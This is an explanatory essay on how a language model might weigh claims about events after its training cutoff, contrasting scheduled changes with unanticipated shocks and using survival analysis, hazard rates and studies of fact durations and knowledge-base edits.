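# Scheduled and unanticipated change as a cue for judging claims about events after a language model's training cutoff

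## What separates a scheduled change from an unanticipated one?

A large language model learns most of what it can recall about the world from a fixed body of text. Its training cutoff is the latest date that this text represents well. The model has no memory of anything later, but people may keep using it for years, and later events will come up in their messages and in the web pages and documents that they or a search tool add to the conversation. A post-cutoff claim is a statement that something happened or changed after the training cutoff. Some of these claims concern changes that an informed person could have expected at the cutoff, such as the end of a president's last permitted term. Others concern unforeseen shocks. The difference might help a model judge whether a claim is true.

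A language model can have more than one training cutoff. Anthropic publishes two dates for its Claude models, the end of the training data and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which its *Claude Fable 5.1* page defines as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Fable 5.1, both dates are in June 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the training data in July 2025. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced another notion, the effective cutoff, which can differ between sources within the training data and is often far from the reported date. Developers also don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later than the published cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that only the release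 date sets a firm upper limit, and even that fails if the developer later adds news to the model's standing instructions.

Developers seldom update a finished model. According to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for locating cutoffs, this is because further training is often impractical for large models and can damage what they learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. So a model's knowledge usually stays fixed from its release until a successor replaces it. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and has promised not to retire it before 1 September 2027, when its knowledge will be at least fourteen months old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra* page from AWS, a cloud service that also offers the model, sets its end of life no earlier than 8 September 2027. Some models have much older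 knowledge. Anthropic lists both Claude Fable 5, with data up to January 2026, and Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023.

A model can check a claim about events before its cutoff against what it learned in training. It can't do this for claims about later events, because its training data covers only the earlier state of affairs. For example, a model with a 2025 cutoff may have learned that a certain person is health minister. It would have learned the same thing whether or not that person resigned in 2026, so the lack of any record of a resignation is not evidence against one.

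A model can still judge a claim on other grounds. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to name the basis of each verdict on a set of false claims about recent events. The options were specific facts from training, general knowledge of the topic, resemblance to a known conspiracy story, and no reliable basis. General knowledge is enough to dismiss the claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips, whatever the date. Knowing which facts tend to change, and when they are due to, is also general knowledge, but it can count in a claim's favour as well as against it.

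To use such knowledge, a model also needs a rough estimate of how much time has passed. Several developers supply the dates needed to work this out. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), the text that Meta's Llama models receive before a conversation gives the cutoff as December 2023, directly above a line with today's date. The templates for Mistral, gpt-oss, Granite and SmolLM3 also include both dates.

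### Two kinds of error

A model can reject real news, as when a user mentions the new president and the model replies that the old one is still in office and the user must be mistaken. Chatbots have made this error about major, well-reported events, and developers sometimes guard against it case by case. Simon Willison, who blogs about language models, quoted a passage from the instructions for Claude Opus 5 about a suspension under US export controls that happened after the model's training data ended. In the passage, Anthropic describes the suspension, tells the model that this notice is its only source of information about it, and asks the model not to deny that it happened.

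The opposite error is to accept false news. For example, a user pastes in a hoax about the death of a head of state, and the model drafts a condolence letter. This can harm people outside the conversation, because later readers may take the model's fluent restatement as confirmation.

A model can avoid rejecting real news by accepting every post-cutoff claim, or avoid accepting hoaxes by rejecting all such claims, but either policy makes the other error more common. To make fewer errors of both kinds, it needs a cue that separates true claims from false ones before anyone checks them.

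A model that withholds judgement about events after its training cutoff avoids saying anything false, but it still has to decide how to respond. In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the company's published standing instructions for the model, Anthropic has Claude acknowledge that it "often can't know either way" about later events, and neither confirm nor deny later claims that it can't verify without a search. If a user asks for a letter to the new health minister and gives a name, the model has to use that name, use the one it remembers, or ask. Each choice depends on an estimate, stated or not, of how likely the change is. Anthropic's rule also doesn't distinguish between a president who was due to leave and one reportedly seized by foreign troops.

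### Date and outcome

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) write in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that many facts "come with an expiration date". They contrast Alaska's capital, which is unlikely to change in twenty years, with its governor, whom nobody can predict that far ahead. They also observe that some changes follow a schedule, such as those tied to the football World Cup, held every four years, and the NBA championship, held every year.

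The timing of a change can be predictable even when its outcome isn't, and vice versa. Anyone can say years ahead roughly when the next World Cup champion will be decided, but hardly anyone can say which team it will be. Every ageing monarch will die, though usually nobody knows when.

Newsrooms used a version of this distinction long before language models existed. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman spent a little over two years observing a daily newspaper and a local television station in one American city. In *Making News by Doing Work*, Tuchman (1973) defined a prescheduled event as one that its convenors announce for a future date, such as a debate on a bill, and an unscheduled event as one that occurs unexpectedly, such as a fire. A third class, nonscheduled news, is news whose publication date editors choose, as when the *New York Times* held the Pentagon Papers for three months before printing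 extracts. Tuchman sorted events by the work they make for reporters. A known date lets an editor plan where to send them, but the editor may still be wrong about the outcome. Tuchman's examples of confident misprediction are two elections, Dewey against Truman and Wilson against Heath, in which the press knew the date but expected the wrong winner.

Judging claims requires slightly tighter definitions. A scheduled change is one whose date or window an informed person could have known from information available before the cutoff, whether or not the outcome was also knowable. An unanticipated change, or shock, has no date known in advance and is unlikely in any given period. The outcome is what the change consists of, such as who wins, what the company releases, or what happens to the person in the post. Six examples vary in how predictable their dates and outcomes were.

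| Change | Could one foresee the date? | Could one foresee the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| A term-limited president leaves office | Yes, often to the day | Yes |
| A candidate wins an open election | Yes, or at least a window | No, though the field is small |
| A company releases the next version in a product line | Roughly | Mostly: a successor, probably with the next number |
| A club dismisses its football coach | No | Partly: the job often ends this way |
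| An elderly leader dies | No | Yes: only the timing is open |
| A foreign force captures a sitting head of state | No | No |

A scheduled change can make a model's remembered answer unlikely even before anyone reports the change. For example, a second-term president of the United States must leave office at noon on a known day in January. After that day, one should expect a report of the departure, and a claim that the same person is still in office would be surprising.

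Exactly what a claim asserts also matters, because one event can give rise to several claims that belong in different rows. "The president has left office" is about as safe as a post-cutoff claim can be. Adding "and the former governor won the election to succeed her" makes the claim as uncertain as an open race. When a leader dies, how predictable the successor is depends on the rules of succession, since a hereditary monarchy has a known heir but a one-party state may not.

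Four of the six examples involve political leaders. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a dataset of leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. Of its 3,025 entries, 64.6 per cent record a regular exit, which includes voluntary retirement, term limits and defeat at the polls. Death by natural causes accounts for 6.1 per cent and removal by another state, of which capture is only one form, for 2.4 per cent. This ordering fits the table. The figures are shares of all entries and do not give the chance that a particular leader goes in a particular year. For an elderly leader, the chance of dying in a given year will be well above what the average suggests. A regular exit also need not be a scheduled one, since a prime minister who resigns after losing the confidence of parliament has followed the rules but left on a date nobody could have known in advance.

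### Why the line is a matter of degree

The coach and the elderly leader fit neither definition well. Neither change has a date, so neither is scheduled. But a shock must also be improbable in any given period, and a coach's dismissal is not improbable over two or three seasons. Tuchman met the same difficulty with fires. Reporters know there will be fires but can't predict where and when the next one will start. Tuchman called such news "specifically unforeseen", and added in a footnote that even unexpected events are only "seemingly" so, because people who recognise an event as a fire or a plane crash already know that such things happen.

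How surprising an undated change is depends on how specific the claim is and how long a period it covers. It is close to certain that some coach in a large league lost his job this season, but it was improbable beforehand that a particular coach would lose his last Tuesday. A given club is also much less likely to have changed coaches one month after a model's cutoff than two years after it. Estimating probabilities puts dated and undated changes on one scale, which labeling them "scheduled" or "unscheduled" can't do.

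Some scheduled dates are also firmer than others. British law fixes only the latest day for a general election, and the prime minister may ask for one sooner. Even firm dates can change. The Tokyo Olympics had one of the firmest dates of any public event, but they were postponed from 2020 to 2021. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) uses the games in a trick question for models. A model asked to answer from the standpoint of 2019 should say they are due in 2020. People can also reverse a planned retirement, as the American football player Tom Brady did in March 2022, a month after announcing his. Legislatures can even abolish term limits, as China's did for the presidency in 2018.

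When a change is scheduled for after the cutoff, a model's training data can include the plan but not the event itself. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) makes this distinction in its instructions for a critic that checks answers as of a given date. The critic may accept that an event "was scheduled", planned or announced if people could have known that at the time. It must reject any statement that the event has already taken place. A plan makes a later report of the event more believable, but how much more depends on whether the plan was based on a constitution, a company's announcement or a rumour.

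The predictability of outcomes is also a matter of degree, as the names of new AI models show. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 were at the top of Anthropic's line-up, and by late November its *Models overview* listed Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Someone in September who guessed the next names by adding one to the last digit would have been right about Fable and wrong about Opus. *LLMLagBench* needs questions that nobody could answer before the news came out, so Pęzik and colleagues had to decide which questions were too predictable. They excluded one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 and kept one about who was shot dead outside a New York hotel in December 2024. They conceded that a model had some chance of guessing the answers to some of the questions they kept.

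### Do models use the difference, and should they?

A model might have a good sense of which facts change and when, yet ignore it when a user reports a change. It might also believe a report of a new product more readily than a report of an invasion for reasons unrelated to timing, for instance because the second resembles the fake news in its training data. Evidence that models know which facts change is therefore not enough to show that they use this knowledge to judge reports.

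A language model's prior expectation of a change can only partly determine whether it should believe a report of that change. The answer also depends on who is reporting the change and how likely the report would be if nothing had happened. It seems sensible to believe reports of expected changes more readily than reports of shocks, but expected changes are also the easiest to fabricate convincingly. On the morning after an election, for example, a false result looks just like a true one. Shocks also do happen, and a model that treats surprise as disproof will fail people who ask for help during one.

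## How likely is a change before anyone reports it?

Suppose a model was trained on data up to 1 June that lists one person as a country's health minister, and the following February a user names someone else. Some ministers leave office in any eight-month period. The chance that this one did is the starting point for the prior, which is the probability of the claim before considering the user's report. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, provides a way to estimate that chance.

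The survival curve S(t) gives the probability that a fact has not changed by time t, measured from the training cutoff. It begins at 1 and falls over time, and the chance of a change by time t is 1 − S(t).

### A constant hazard

The hazard, h, is the chance per unit of time that a fact changes now, given that it has not changed so far. In the simplest case h is the same at every moment. Over a very short step of time the fact then survives with probability 1 minus h times the length of the step. Multiplying these probabilities over many tiny steps gives S(t) = exp(−ht), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. So

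P(change) = 1 − exp(−ht)

If the minister's hazard is 0.3 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of a change within eight months is 1 − exp(−0.3 × 2/3), or 18 per cent. Within two years it is 45 per cent rather than 60, because ministers who leave in the first year can't leave again in the second. A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. For example, a fact that changes three times a year on average has a hazard of 3.

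Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same curve to the chance that an AI agent gets through a long task without failing. Ord points out that doubling the duration squares the chance of survival. The minister has an 82 per cent chance of lasting eight months and therefore a 67 per cent chance of lasting sixteen. A constant hazard also implies a half-life, the time after which the chance of survival is one half. The minister's half-life is about 2.3 years. It is the same from any starting point, so a minister ten years into the job is as likely to leave this month as one appointed last week. That is often unrealistic, and Ord treats the constant hazard as a baseline for measuring deviations.

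Half-lives differ greatly between kinds of fact. *HALO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses one half-life for fast-changing facts and another for slow-changing ones to filter outdated entries from databases of dated facts. Its predictions worked best with a half-life of about 80 days on one dataset of news events and about 160 days on another. With those half-lives, 88 per cent of facts in the first dataset and 65 per cent in the second would change within eight months. However, the half-lives were tuned to improve predictions, so they do not directly measure how long facts last. The method also sets the half-life at half the average time between updates, but under a constant hazard it would be 69 per cent of that average.

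### Adding the calendar

A constant hazard spreads risk evenly over time, so it leaves almost no chance of a change at any one moment, which is plainly wrong for noon on inauguration day. Fontana and Schmidt (2016) addressed the same problem in bond pricing in *General dynamic term structures under default risk*. Borrowers often default on payment dates known in advance, as Argentina did on 30 July 2014 and Greece on 30 June 2015, but the usual models assigned no probability to a default on exactly those dates. Fontana and Schmidt added a separate term for these "risky dates". They also mention Brexit and the 2016 American election as political events that made markets jump on scheduled dates.

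With scheduled dates included, the chance of a change is

P(change) = 1 − exp(−∫h dt) × Π(1 − q_k)

The integral, ∫h dt, adds up the hazard over the time since the cutoff, and equals ht when the hazard is constant. The chance that the k-th scheduled date brings a change is q_k, so 1 − q_k is the chance that the fact survives that date. Π multiplies the values of 1 − q_k for every scheduled date between the cutoff and the claim. *Dynamic Modeling and Statistical Analysis of Event Times* (2007) derives both the exponential and the product from one general expression for survival. If a November election has an even chance of ending the health minister's tenure, the chance of a change by February rises from 18 to 59 per cent.

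Probability theory has a distinction similar to the one between scheduled changes and shocks. *From the decompositions of a stopping time to risk premium decompositions* (2009) explains that any random time has an "accessible" part, which falls on moments that can be seen coming, and a "totally inaccessible" part, which never does. This division is essentially unique, and people who disagree about the probabilities will still divide the time in the same way if they agree on what is possible. The division does depend on the information available. For example, a resignation that the cabinet agreed in private is a scheduled change given what the cabinet knows, but a shock given the information available to anyone else, including a language model.

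The formula can give the wrong answer when the same hidden cause affects both the hazard and the chance of a change on scheduled dates. *Filtering Credit Risk with Stochastic Discontinuities* (2026) models firms that can default either between announcements of their results or at an announcement, and finds that the two risks don't separate into independent parts. The same can happen in politics. Suppose a prime minister is equally likely to be popular or unpopular, and the model has no information about which. A popular one has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the next election and then an 80 per cent chance of winning it. For an unpopular one the figures are 50 and 40 per cent. Multiplying the averages, 70 and 60 per cent, gives a 42 per cent chance of surviving both. The true chance is 46 per cent, because most prime ministers who reach the election are popular. The formula gives the right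 answer if q_k is the chance of a change among those who have lasted until that date, which here is 34 per cent instead of 40.

A model also can't list dates that people set after its cutoff. Fontana and Schmidt give the example of a country that seems certain to repay its debts until a catastrophe or market crash makes its next payment date risky. Similarly, the date of an early election becomes public when a prime minister calls it, but it isn't in the training data of a model trained before the announcement. For that model, the chance of an early election is part of the hazard.

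### How firm is a term limit?

A term limit makes q_k almost 1 in some countries, but presidents often try to get round the limits. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) surveyed 234 expiries of presidential terms in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay in power, and 67 per cent of the 60 attempts succeeded. Together these shares suggest that about 22 per cent of limits failed, which would put q_k at 0.78. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of the presidents tried. If the same share of those attempts succeeded, q_k there would be only about two-thirds. Both estimates of q_k are slightly too low for the claim that a president has left office, because Versteeg and colleagues count it as a success when a president steps down but goes on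 governing through a chosen successor.

A model can often improve on these averages, because attempts to stay in office are usually visible beforehand. None of the presidents in the survey ignored the constitution outright, and forty of the sixty attempts involved amending it. Cameroon removed its term limits in 2008, three years before President Biya's tenure was due to end, and Rwanda amended its constitution two years before President Kagame's was. If a model's training data runs to within eight months of the end of a term and contains no sign of such an attempt, the chance of a departure is higher than an estimate based only on the country's record. The model still can't be certain, because a court ruling or a postponed election can come late. In the United States, a president would need an amendment ratified by three-quarters of the states, so 0.99 is a reasonable illustrative value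 for q_k there.

### From a change to a particular change

Most claims specify what the new state of affairs is, so their prior has another factor:

P(claim) = P(change) × P(this outcome given a change)

If a president's last permitted term ends in January, the probability that someone else holds the office is about 99 per cent by February, but who that is remains uncertain. A claim that names a successor who had a 40 per cent chance when the training data ended therefore has a prior of only about 40 per cent.

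The outcome can depend on how the change came about. If an American president dies in office, the vice-president takes over, while the winner of the election takes over at the end of the term. Statisticians call such alternatives competing risks and give each one its own hazard. *Identifying the determinants of soccer coach turnover by competing risks models* (2026) does this for the different ways coaches in Italy's top football league leave their jobs. *Continuous-Time, Discrete-Event Simulation from Counting Processes* (2016) derives the chance that a particular outcome has occurred by a given time when some risks are dated and others are not. The calculation multiplies the chance that nothing has changed yet by the chance of a change to that outcome at each moment, then adds up the results. A vice-president who isn't standing for election can become president only if the incumbent leaves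 office early. With a hazard of 0.02 a year, the chance of that between June and January is about 1 per cent.

### Six worked examples

The table applies the formula to the six changes from the previous section. The cutoff is 1 June, and the claim reaches the model either eight months or two years later. The open election is in the first November after the cutoff, and the term-limited president must leave the following January. All the inputs are invented for illustration, and real rates have to come from records of similar cases. Hazards are per year, and "share" means the chance of the claimed outcome given a change.

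| Claim | Illustrative inputs | Change within 8 months | Claim true at 8 months | Change within 2 years | Claim true at 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The term-limited president has left office | h = 0.02, q = 0.99, share 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| A named candidate won the open election | q = 0.98, share 0.4 | 98% | 39% | 98% | 39% |
| The company released its next version, with the next number | h = 2, share 0.8 | 74% | 59% | 98% | 79% |
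| The club dismissed its coach | h = 0.6 for any exit, share 0.7 | 33% | 23% | 70% | 49% |
| The elderly leader died | h = 0.1, share 1 | 6% | 6% | 18% | 18% |
| A foreign force captured the head of state | h = 0.001 for any removal by a foreign force, share 0.3 | 0.07% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.06% |

In the election example, the change is that someone wins, and the remaining 2 per cent allows for a postponement or an unresolved count. In the coach example, the hazard covers every kind of departure, and the share excludes coaches who resigned or left by agreement.

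A capture is three times as likely within two years of the cutoff as within eight months, and a dismissal is about twice as likely. The extra time doesn't change the probabilities for the president or the election, because both dates had passed by eight months. After two years the dismissal is more likely than the named candidate's victory, 49 per cent against 39, even though only the election was scheduled. But the claim that the club dismissed its coach on one particular day eight months after the cutoff has a prior of less than one in a thousand.

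The probability of a scheduled change jumps on the scheduled date. If the cutoff had been 1 March and the claim had come on 1 November, the gap would still be eight months, but the president's term would not yet have ended, and the prior for her departure would be about 1 per cent instead of 99. To judge a claim about a scheduled change, a model therefore needs the dates that fall within the gap, because the gap's length alone is of very little use.

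### When the dates are uncertain

Without today's date, a model has to average over the possible dates. Suppose it has the same cutoff of 1 June and gives equal weight to gaps of four, eight, twelve and twenty-four months. Only the shortest gap ends before the president's last day in January, so the prior for her departure is about 74 per cent, the average of about 1 per cent and three figures of 99 per cent. Even a model that has the constitution's rules right can be unsure whether a president has left. For the coach's departure, the average is 42 per cent, close to the 45 per cent for the average gap of a year. Uncertainty about the date therefore matters most for scheduled changes. Giving today's date at the start of the conversation removes this uncertainty.

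The date from which to count elapsed time can also be uncertain, because effective cutoffs differ, as Cheng and colleagues found. If the last text to mention a small town's mayor dates from eighteen months before the official cutoff, a claim about the mayor eight months after the cutoff concerns a gap of twenty-six months since that text.

The model may also have been wrong from the start. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates answers that were correct during training from names of people who never held the post. If the model's answer for health minister had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong at the cutoff, the chance that it is wrong eight months later is 26 per cent instead of 18.

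### Rising, falling and flat hazards

With a constant hazard, it doesn't matter how long a fact had already lasted at the cutoff, but hazards often rise or fall with the fact's age. Human mortality rises steeply with age, so the elderly leader's 18 per cent over two years is slightly too low if 0.1 is the hazard at the start. The hazard also rises for products on a regular cycle. If a company always releases a new version five to seven months after the last one, a release within eight months is practically certain, while the constant hazard in the table gives only 74 per cent.

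Other things become less likely to disappear as they age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) formulates Lindy's law as saying that the expected remaining life of non-perishable things, such as technologies, is proportional to their present age. If expected remaining life equals present age, the hazard is 2 divided by the age. A file format in use for ten years would then have a 12 per cent chance of disappearing within eight months, and one in use for forty years would have a 3 per cent chance.

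In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) tested which pattern is more common by fitting a curve to the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and to 1,163 simulated patient records. The curve's shape parameter is below 1 for a falling hazard, 1 for a flat one and above 1 for a rising one. It was below 1 for every group of Wikipedia facts that ever changed and for nine of the ten groups of medical facts. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, at 1.48, which Karhade attributes to their fixed schedules, in which each dose is more likely than the one before to be the last. This fits the idea that schedules make hazards rise, but it rests on 64 entries from a simulator. The Wikipedia results are also partly a measure of how editors work, because substantial rewording was counted as a change.

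The overall hazard can also fall when no single fact becomes safer. Ord notes that this happens in a mixture of cases with different constant hazards. Suppose half of all ministers have a hazard of 0.1 a year and the other half a hazard of 1. The average at the cutoff is 0.55, but among ministers still in office two years later it is 0.23, because most of those with the higher hazard have left. Karhade's groups may contain mixtures of this kind. The falling average is still the right rate for a model that can't tell the two kinds of minister apart.

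A political leader's risk of losing power may rise or fall with time in office. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), a set of forecasts of leaders losing power by irregular means, includes months in office because leaders may consolidate their power over time but may also create discontent among those whom the regime doesn't represent. A coach's hazard depends on results as well as time in the job. *Identifying the determinants of soccer coach turnover by competing risks models* reports such effects as hazard ratios, where a ratio of 1.2 means that one more unit of a factor raises the hazard by about 20 per cent. A model has no results from matches played after its cutoff, so its estimate has to average over good and bad seasons.

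### One shock and many

Each shock in the table is improbable, but there are many possible shocks, such as a particular government falling, a particular bank failing or a particular volcano erupting. If 500 independent shocks each had a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year, the chance that none happened would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. The chance of at least one would be 99.3 per cent, and the chance of three or more would be about 88 per cent. Over eight months, the chance of at least one would still be 96.5 per cent.

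On average, five of the 500 possible shocks will happen each year. The book *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how to divide a count of events into a part that one could have forecast from the past and a remaining surprise. Here one can forecast that about five shocks will happen, but not which ones.

Real shocks are not fully independent, since a war can bring down governments and banks together. If the 500 events fell into 50 groups of ten, and the events in each group always happened together, the average would still be five a year, but the chance of at least one would drop to 39 per cent. But 500 is a small number for a world with nearly two hundred countries and many thousands of prominent people and companies.

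Surprising news is therefore not in itself a sign of fabrication. A model that rejected every claim with a prior of 1 per cent or less would deny about five true events if users told it about all of the year's real shocks in this example. The low prior still counts against each particular claim, because a hoaxer can pick from the same 500 possibilities. Whether a claim is more likely true than false also depends on how often people report such an event when it hasn't happened, which the prior doesn't measure.

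## Where do base rates of change come from, and how good are they?

The worked examples above used invented hazard rates, but real ones have to come from records of how long similar facts have lasted. Some researchers count past changes in these records, while others use the records to train a model that predicts how long a particular fact will last.

### Predicting how long a fact will last

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, introduced fact duration prediction, in which a system receives a statement, such as "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens", and predicts how long it stayed true, in this case four years. They used BERT, a small language model from 2018. They added the word "lasting" and two blanks to each statement, one for a number and one for a unit, and trained the model to predict the duration from the blanks.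 One version assigned probabilities to 13 possible durations, and another predicted a single figure.

The training data came from Wikidata and news articles. Wikidata, a public database that volunteers and bots edit, supplied timelines for 70 kinds of fact, such as where a person lived. Each duration ran from the start of one answer to the start of the next. The news data consisted of sentences from CNN and the *Daily Mail* that mention a duration, such as a report of a goalkeeper's new 12-month contract. Training on the news alone gave much worse predictions than training on the timelines alone. News reports mention durations from seconds to centuries, while the facts in the test mostly change over months to decades, and Zhang and Choi suspect that this difference contributed to the worse predictions.

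They tested the system on SituatedQA, their earlier collection of real search queries with dated answers. Of the 322 test questions, 157 had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. If the hazard were constant, that would be a rate of 0.22 a year and a half-life of about three years. However, the answer to every test question had already changed at least once, so the rate is too high for facts in general.

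The system predicted 65 per cent of durations to within three years, compared with 11 per cent for guessing the average duration every time. The mean error improved much less, probably because a few very long-lasting facts produce very large errors. It was more than eight years for the system and 10.6 years for guessing the average.

Zhang and Choi then used the durations to correct the confidence of two older question-answering systems, one that answers from memory and one that first looks up passages in Wikipedia. Both had 2018 data, and their accuracy fell from 36 and 38 per cent on 2018 answers to about 17 per cent on 2021 answers. The correction multiplied each system's confidence in an answer by the predicted chance that the fact would last at least as long as the time elapsed. This reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.265 to 0.131 for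 the first system and from 0.433 to 0.235 for the second. Zhang and Choi describe this as a reduction of 50 to 60 per cent, but these figures give 51 and 46 per cent. Knowing exactly which answers had changed would have reduced the error by 56 and 60 per cent.

Most of this gain did not depend on knowing which facts were likely to change. When Zhang and Choi lowered every confidence by the same amount, keeping the total reduction equal, the errors fell to 0.180 and 0.259, which is about 63 per cent of the improvement for the first system and 88 per cent for the second. The individual durations also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one stayed at 77 per cent for the first system and rose from 63 to 65 per cent for the second. A rough overall rate of change can therefore make a model suitably cautious.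 Judging a particular claim requires knowing which facts are likely to have changed, and the evidence that individual durations help with this is much weaker.

Later datasets classify questions differently but don't measure durations more accurately. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) only separates questions whose answers change from those whose answers don't. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) uses twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "not expected to change". It also marks the 1,121 of its 4,031 questions whose rate of change depends on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change daily during the Games but not between them.

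Piryani and colleagues labelled their questions using a language model, Llama 3.3, which classified each question 13 times. Six graduate students checked a sample of 240 questions, and their majority verdict matched the label 76 per cent of the time. Both the labels and the check are therefore judgments about rates of change, which may not match the actual rates. One of the paper's examples of a slow and steady rate is the question of who runs Twitter, but the company had three new chief executives between November 2021 and June 2023.

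### Why the start date matters

Zhang and Choi's basic rule lowers confidence in a fact when the time since the training cutoff exceeds the fact's predicted duration. For simplicity, they ignore when the fact began. Suppose a president is seven years into an eight-year limit when the training data ends, and a user asks two years later who holds the office. Only two years have passed since the cutoff, less than the predicted eight, so the rule leaves the model fully confident in the old president, even though she left office a year ago. Counting from the start of her presidency gives nine years, which exceeds the predicted eight, so the model should drop its old answer.

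Zhang and Choi acknowledge this and give the correct comparison, which adds the predicted duration to the start date. They expect the omission to matter less when the gap is short compared with typical durations, but it can still matter a good deal. For example, if terms last exactly eight years and the cutoff falls at a random point in a term, a two-year gap makes the rule wrong in one case out of four.

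Spreading the prediction over several durations doesn't solve the problem. Let L(t) be the chance that a fact lasts at least t years from its start. If the fact is already a years old at the cutoff, the chance that it lasts another m years is

L(a + m) / L(a)

To adjust a model's confidence in a fact after m years, Zhang and Choi use L(m), the probability that such a fact lasts at least m years. This ignores how long the fact has already been true. Suppose 40 per cent of presidents serve four years and the other 60 per cent serve eight. L(2) is then 100 per cent, so the model's confidence does not fall after two years. For a president already seven years into office, the correct calculation is L(9)/L(7), which is zero because no president serves nine years.

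With a constant hazard, the two expressions are equal, because a fact's age doesn't affect its risk of changing. Leaving out the start date is therefore harmless for shocks that are equally likely at any time, but it causes errors for scheduled changes, which are the easiest to predict. A model usually has the information to avoid these errors, since text about a president tends to mention when the term began. One prompt in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) includes the equivalent information, giving the number of years a pharaoh has already ruled and asking for the total length of the reign.

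The omission also affects undated events that are overdue. Zhang and Choi give the example of a question about the year of Iceland's latest volcanic eruption. In 2018 the answer was 2010, and their system predicted that this answer would last ten years. When a new eruption began in March 2021, only three years had passed since 2018, so the system didn't yet expect a change. If it had counted the ten years from 2010, it would have treated the old answer as doubtful from 2020.

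The version that predicts a single figure also makes no allowance for unexpected change, because its confidence stays at full until the predicted duration runs out and then drops to zero. The version that spreads its prediction over a range of durations lowers confidence gradually. It had the lower calibration error for both question-answering systems, even though its duration estimates were slightly worse on average.

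### Counting past changes

The simplest estimate of a hazard is the number of changes divided by the total time during which a change could have happened. Suppose a researcher follows 100 ministers for a year and their true hazard is 0.3 per year. About 26 will leave, and the 100 will serve a total of about 86 years during the study. Dividing 26 by 86 recovers the true hazard of 0.3. If the researcher looked only at the 26 who left, their average time before leaving would be less than six months, which suggests a hazard of about 2 per year. This estimate is about seven times too high because it leaves out the time served by the ministers who stayed.

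Ding and colleagues risk this error in *HALO*. They use a classifier to sort facts into the fast and slow groups, then calculate each group's half-life from the average time between its past updates. The average includes only completed intervals. One of the three datasets covers only 2014, so it can't contain an interval longer than a year. Filtering with *HALO* improved all five forecasting models they tested, but the best model's score on the 2014 data rose only from 48.0 to 48.2. These results suggest that removing old records can help, but they provide little evidence about whether the half-lives are accurate.

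Karhade uses survival analysis, which counts facts that haven't changed yet as lasting at least as long as they have so far. The method also lets the rate of change depend on how often people record a fact and how much its value changes between records. In the Wikipedia data, the median lifetime was about six weeks for an article's opening sentence, three months for a section summary, and ten years for a field in the box of key facts beside an article. Categories, such as "British scientists", had a median of twenty years, but none was ever replaced, so that figure reflects how long Wikipedia has existed and is only a minimum.

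Such large differences make a single rate for all facts a poor choice. In Karhade's test on simulated data, a search system had to find facts that were still current. Its ranking score was 0.274 when it ignored the age of facts, 0.015 when it discounted all facts at the same rate, and 0.260 when it used separate rates for different kinds of fact, settings and individuals. On some other measures, the separate rates did a little better than ignoring age.

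### Edits and events

A rate based on all edits will be too high for judging claims about the world, because an edit may correct a mistake, fill a gap or improve the wording rather than record a recent event. Karhade's sample, for example, includes the article on the Roman Empire, whose opening sentence can change every few weeks even though the empire ended centuries ago.

Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022), in *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, measured how far edits to a knowledge base can outnumber real changes. Of 27 edits to the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's Wikidata entry in 2018, only two reflected real changes, such as his move to Juventus. Ten added older information, such as his father's name, and fifteen were corrections, such as changing his height from 185 to 185.4 centimetres. Of 200 edits from 2020 to the entries of Premier League footballers, 9 per cent reflected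 real changes, 62 per cent were late additions and 29 per cent were corrections. Even for a player's team, only 17 per cent of edits reflected real changes, so a rate of team changes based on all edits would be about six times too high.

Other records have the same problem. *MQuAKE* (2023), a test of methods for updating a model's knowledge, compares copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. Most of the differences were changes in classification, such as relabelling the *Encyclopédie* from an encyclopedia to a written work. *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024) uses a trained classifier to label edits in a collection of revised news articles, and counts 102,499 factual edits to existing sentences and 644,243 stylistic ones.

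Larger datasets don't remove the problem. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) extracts the changes from 2.3 billion revisions of Wikidata, then sets aside astronomical objects, scholarly articles and entries with few changes. Of the 31 million entries left, the most revised is *The Call of the Wild*, Jack London's 1903 novel. Editors had made 22,238 changes to its list of editions and translations.

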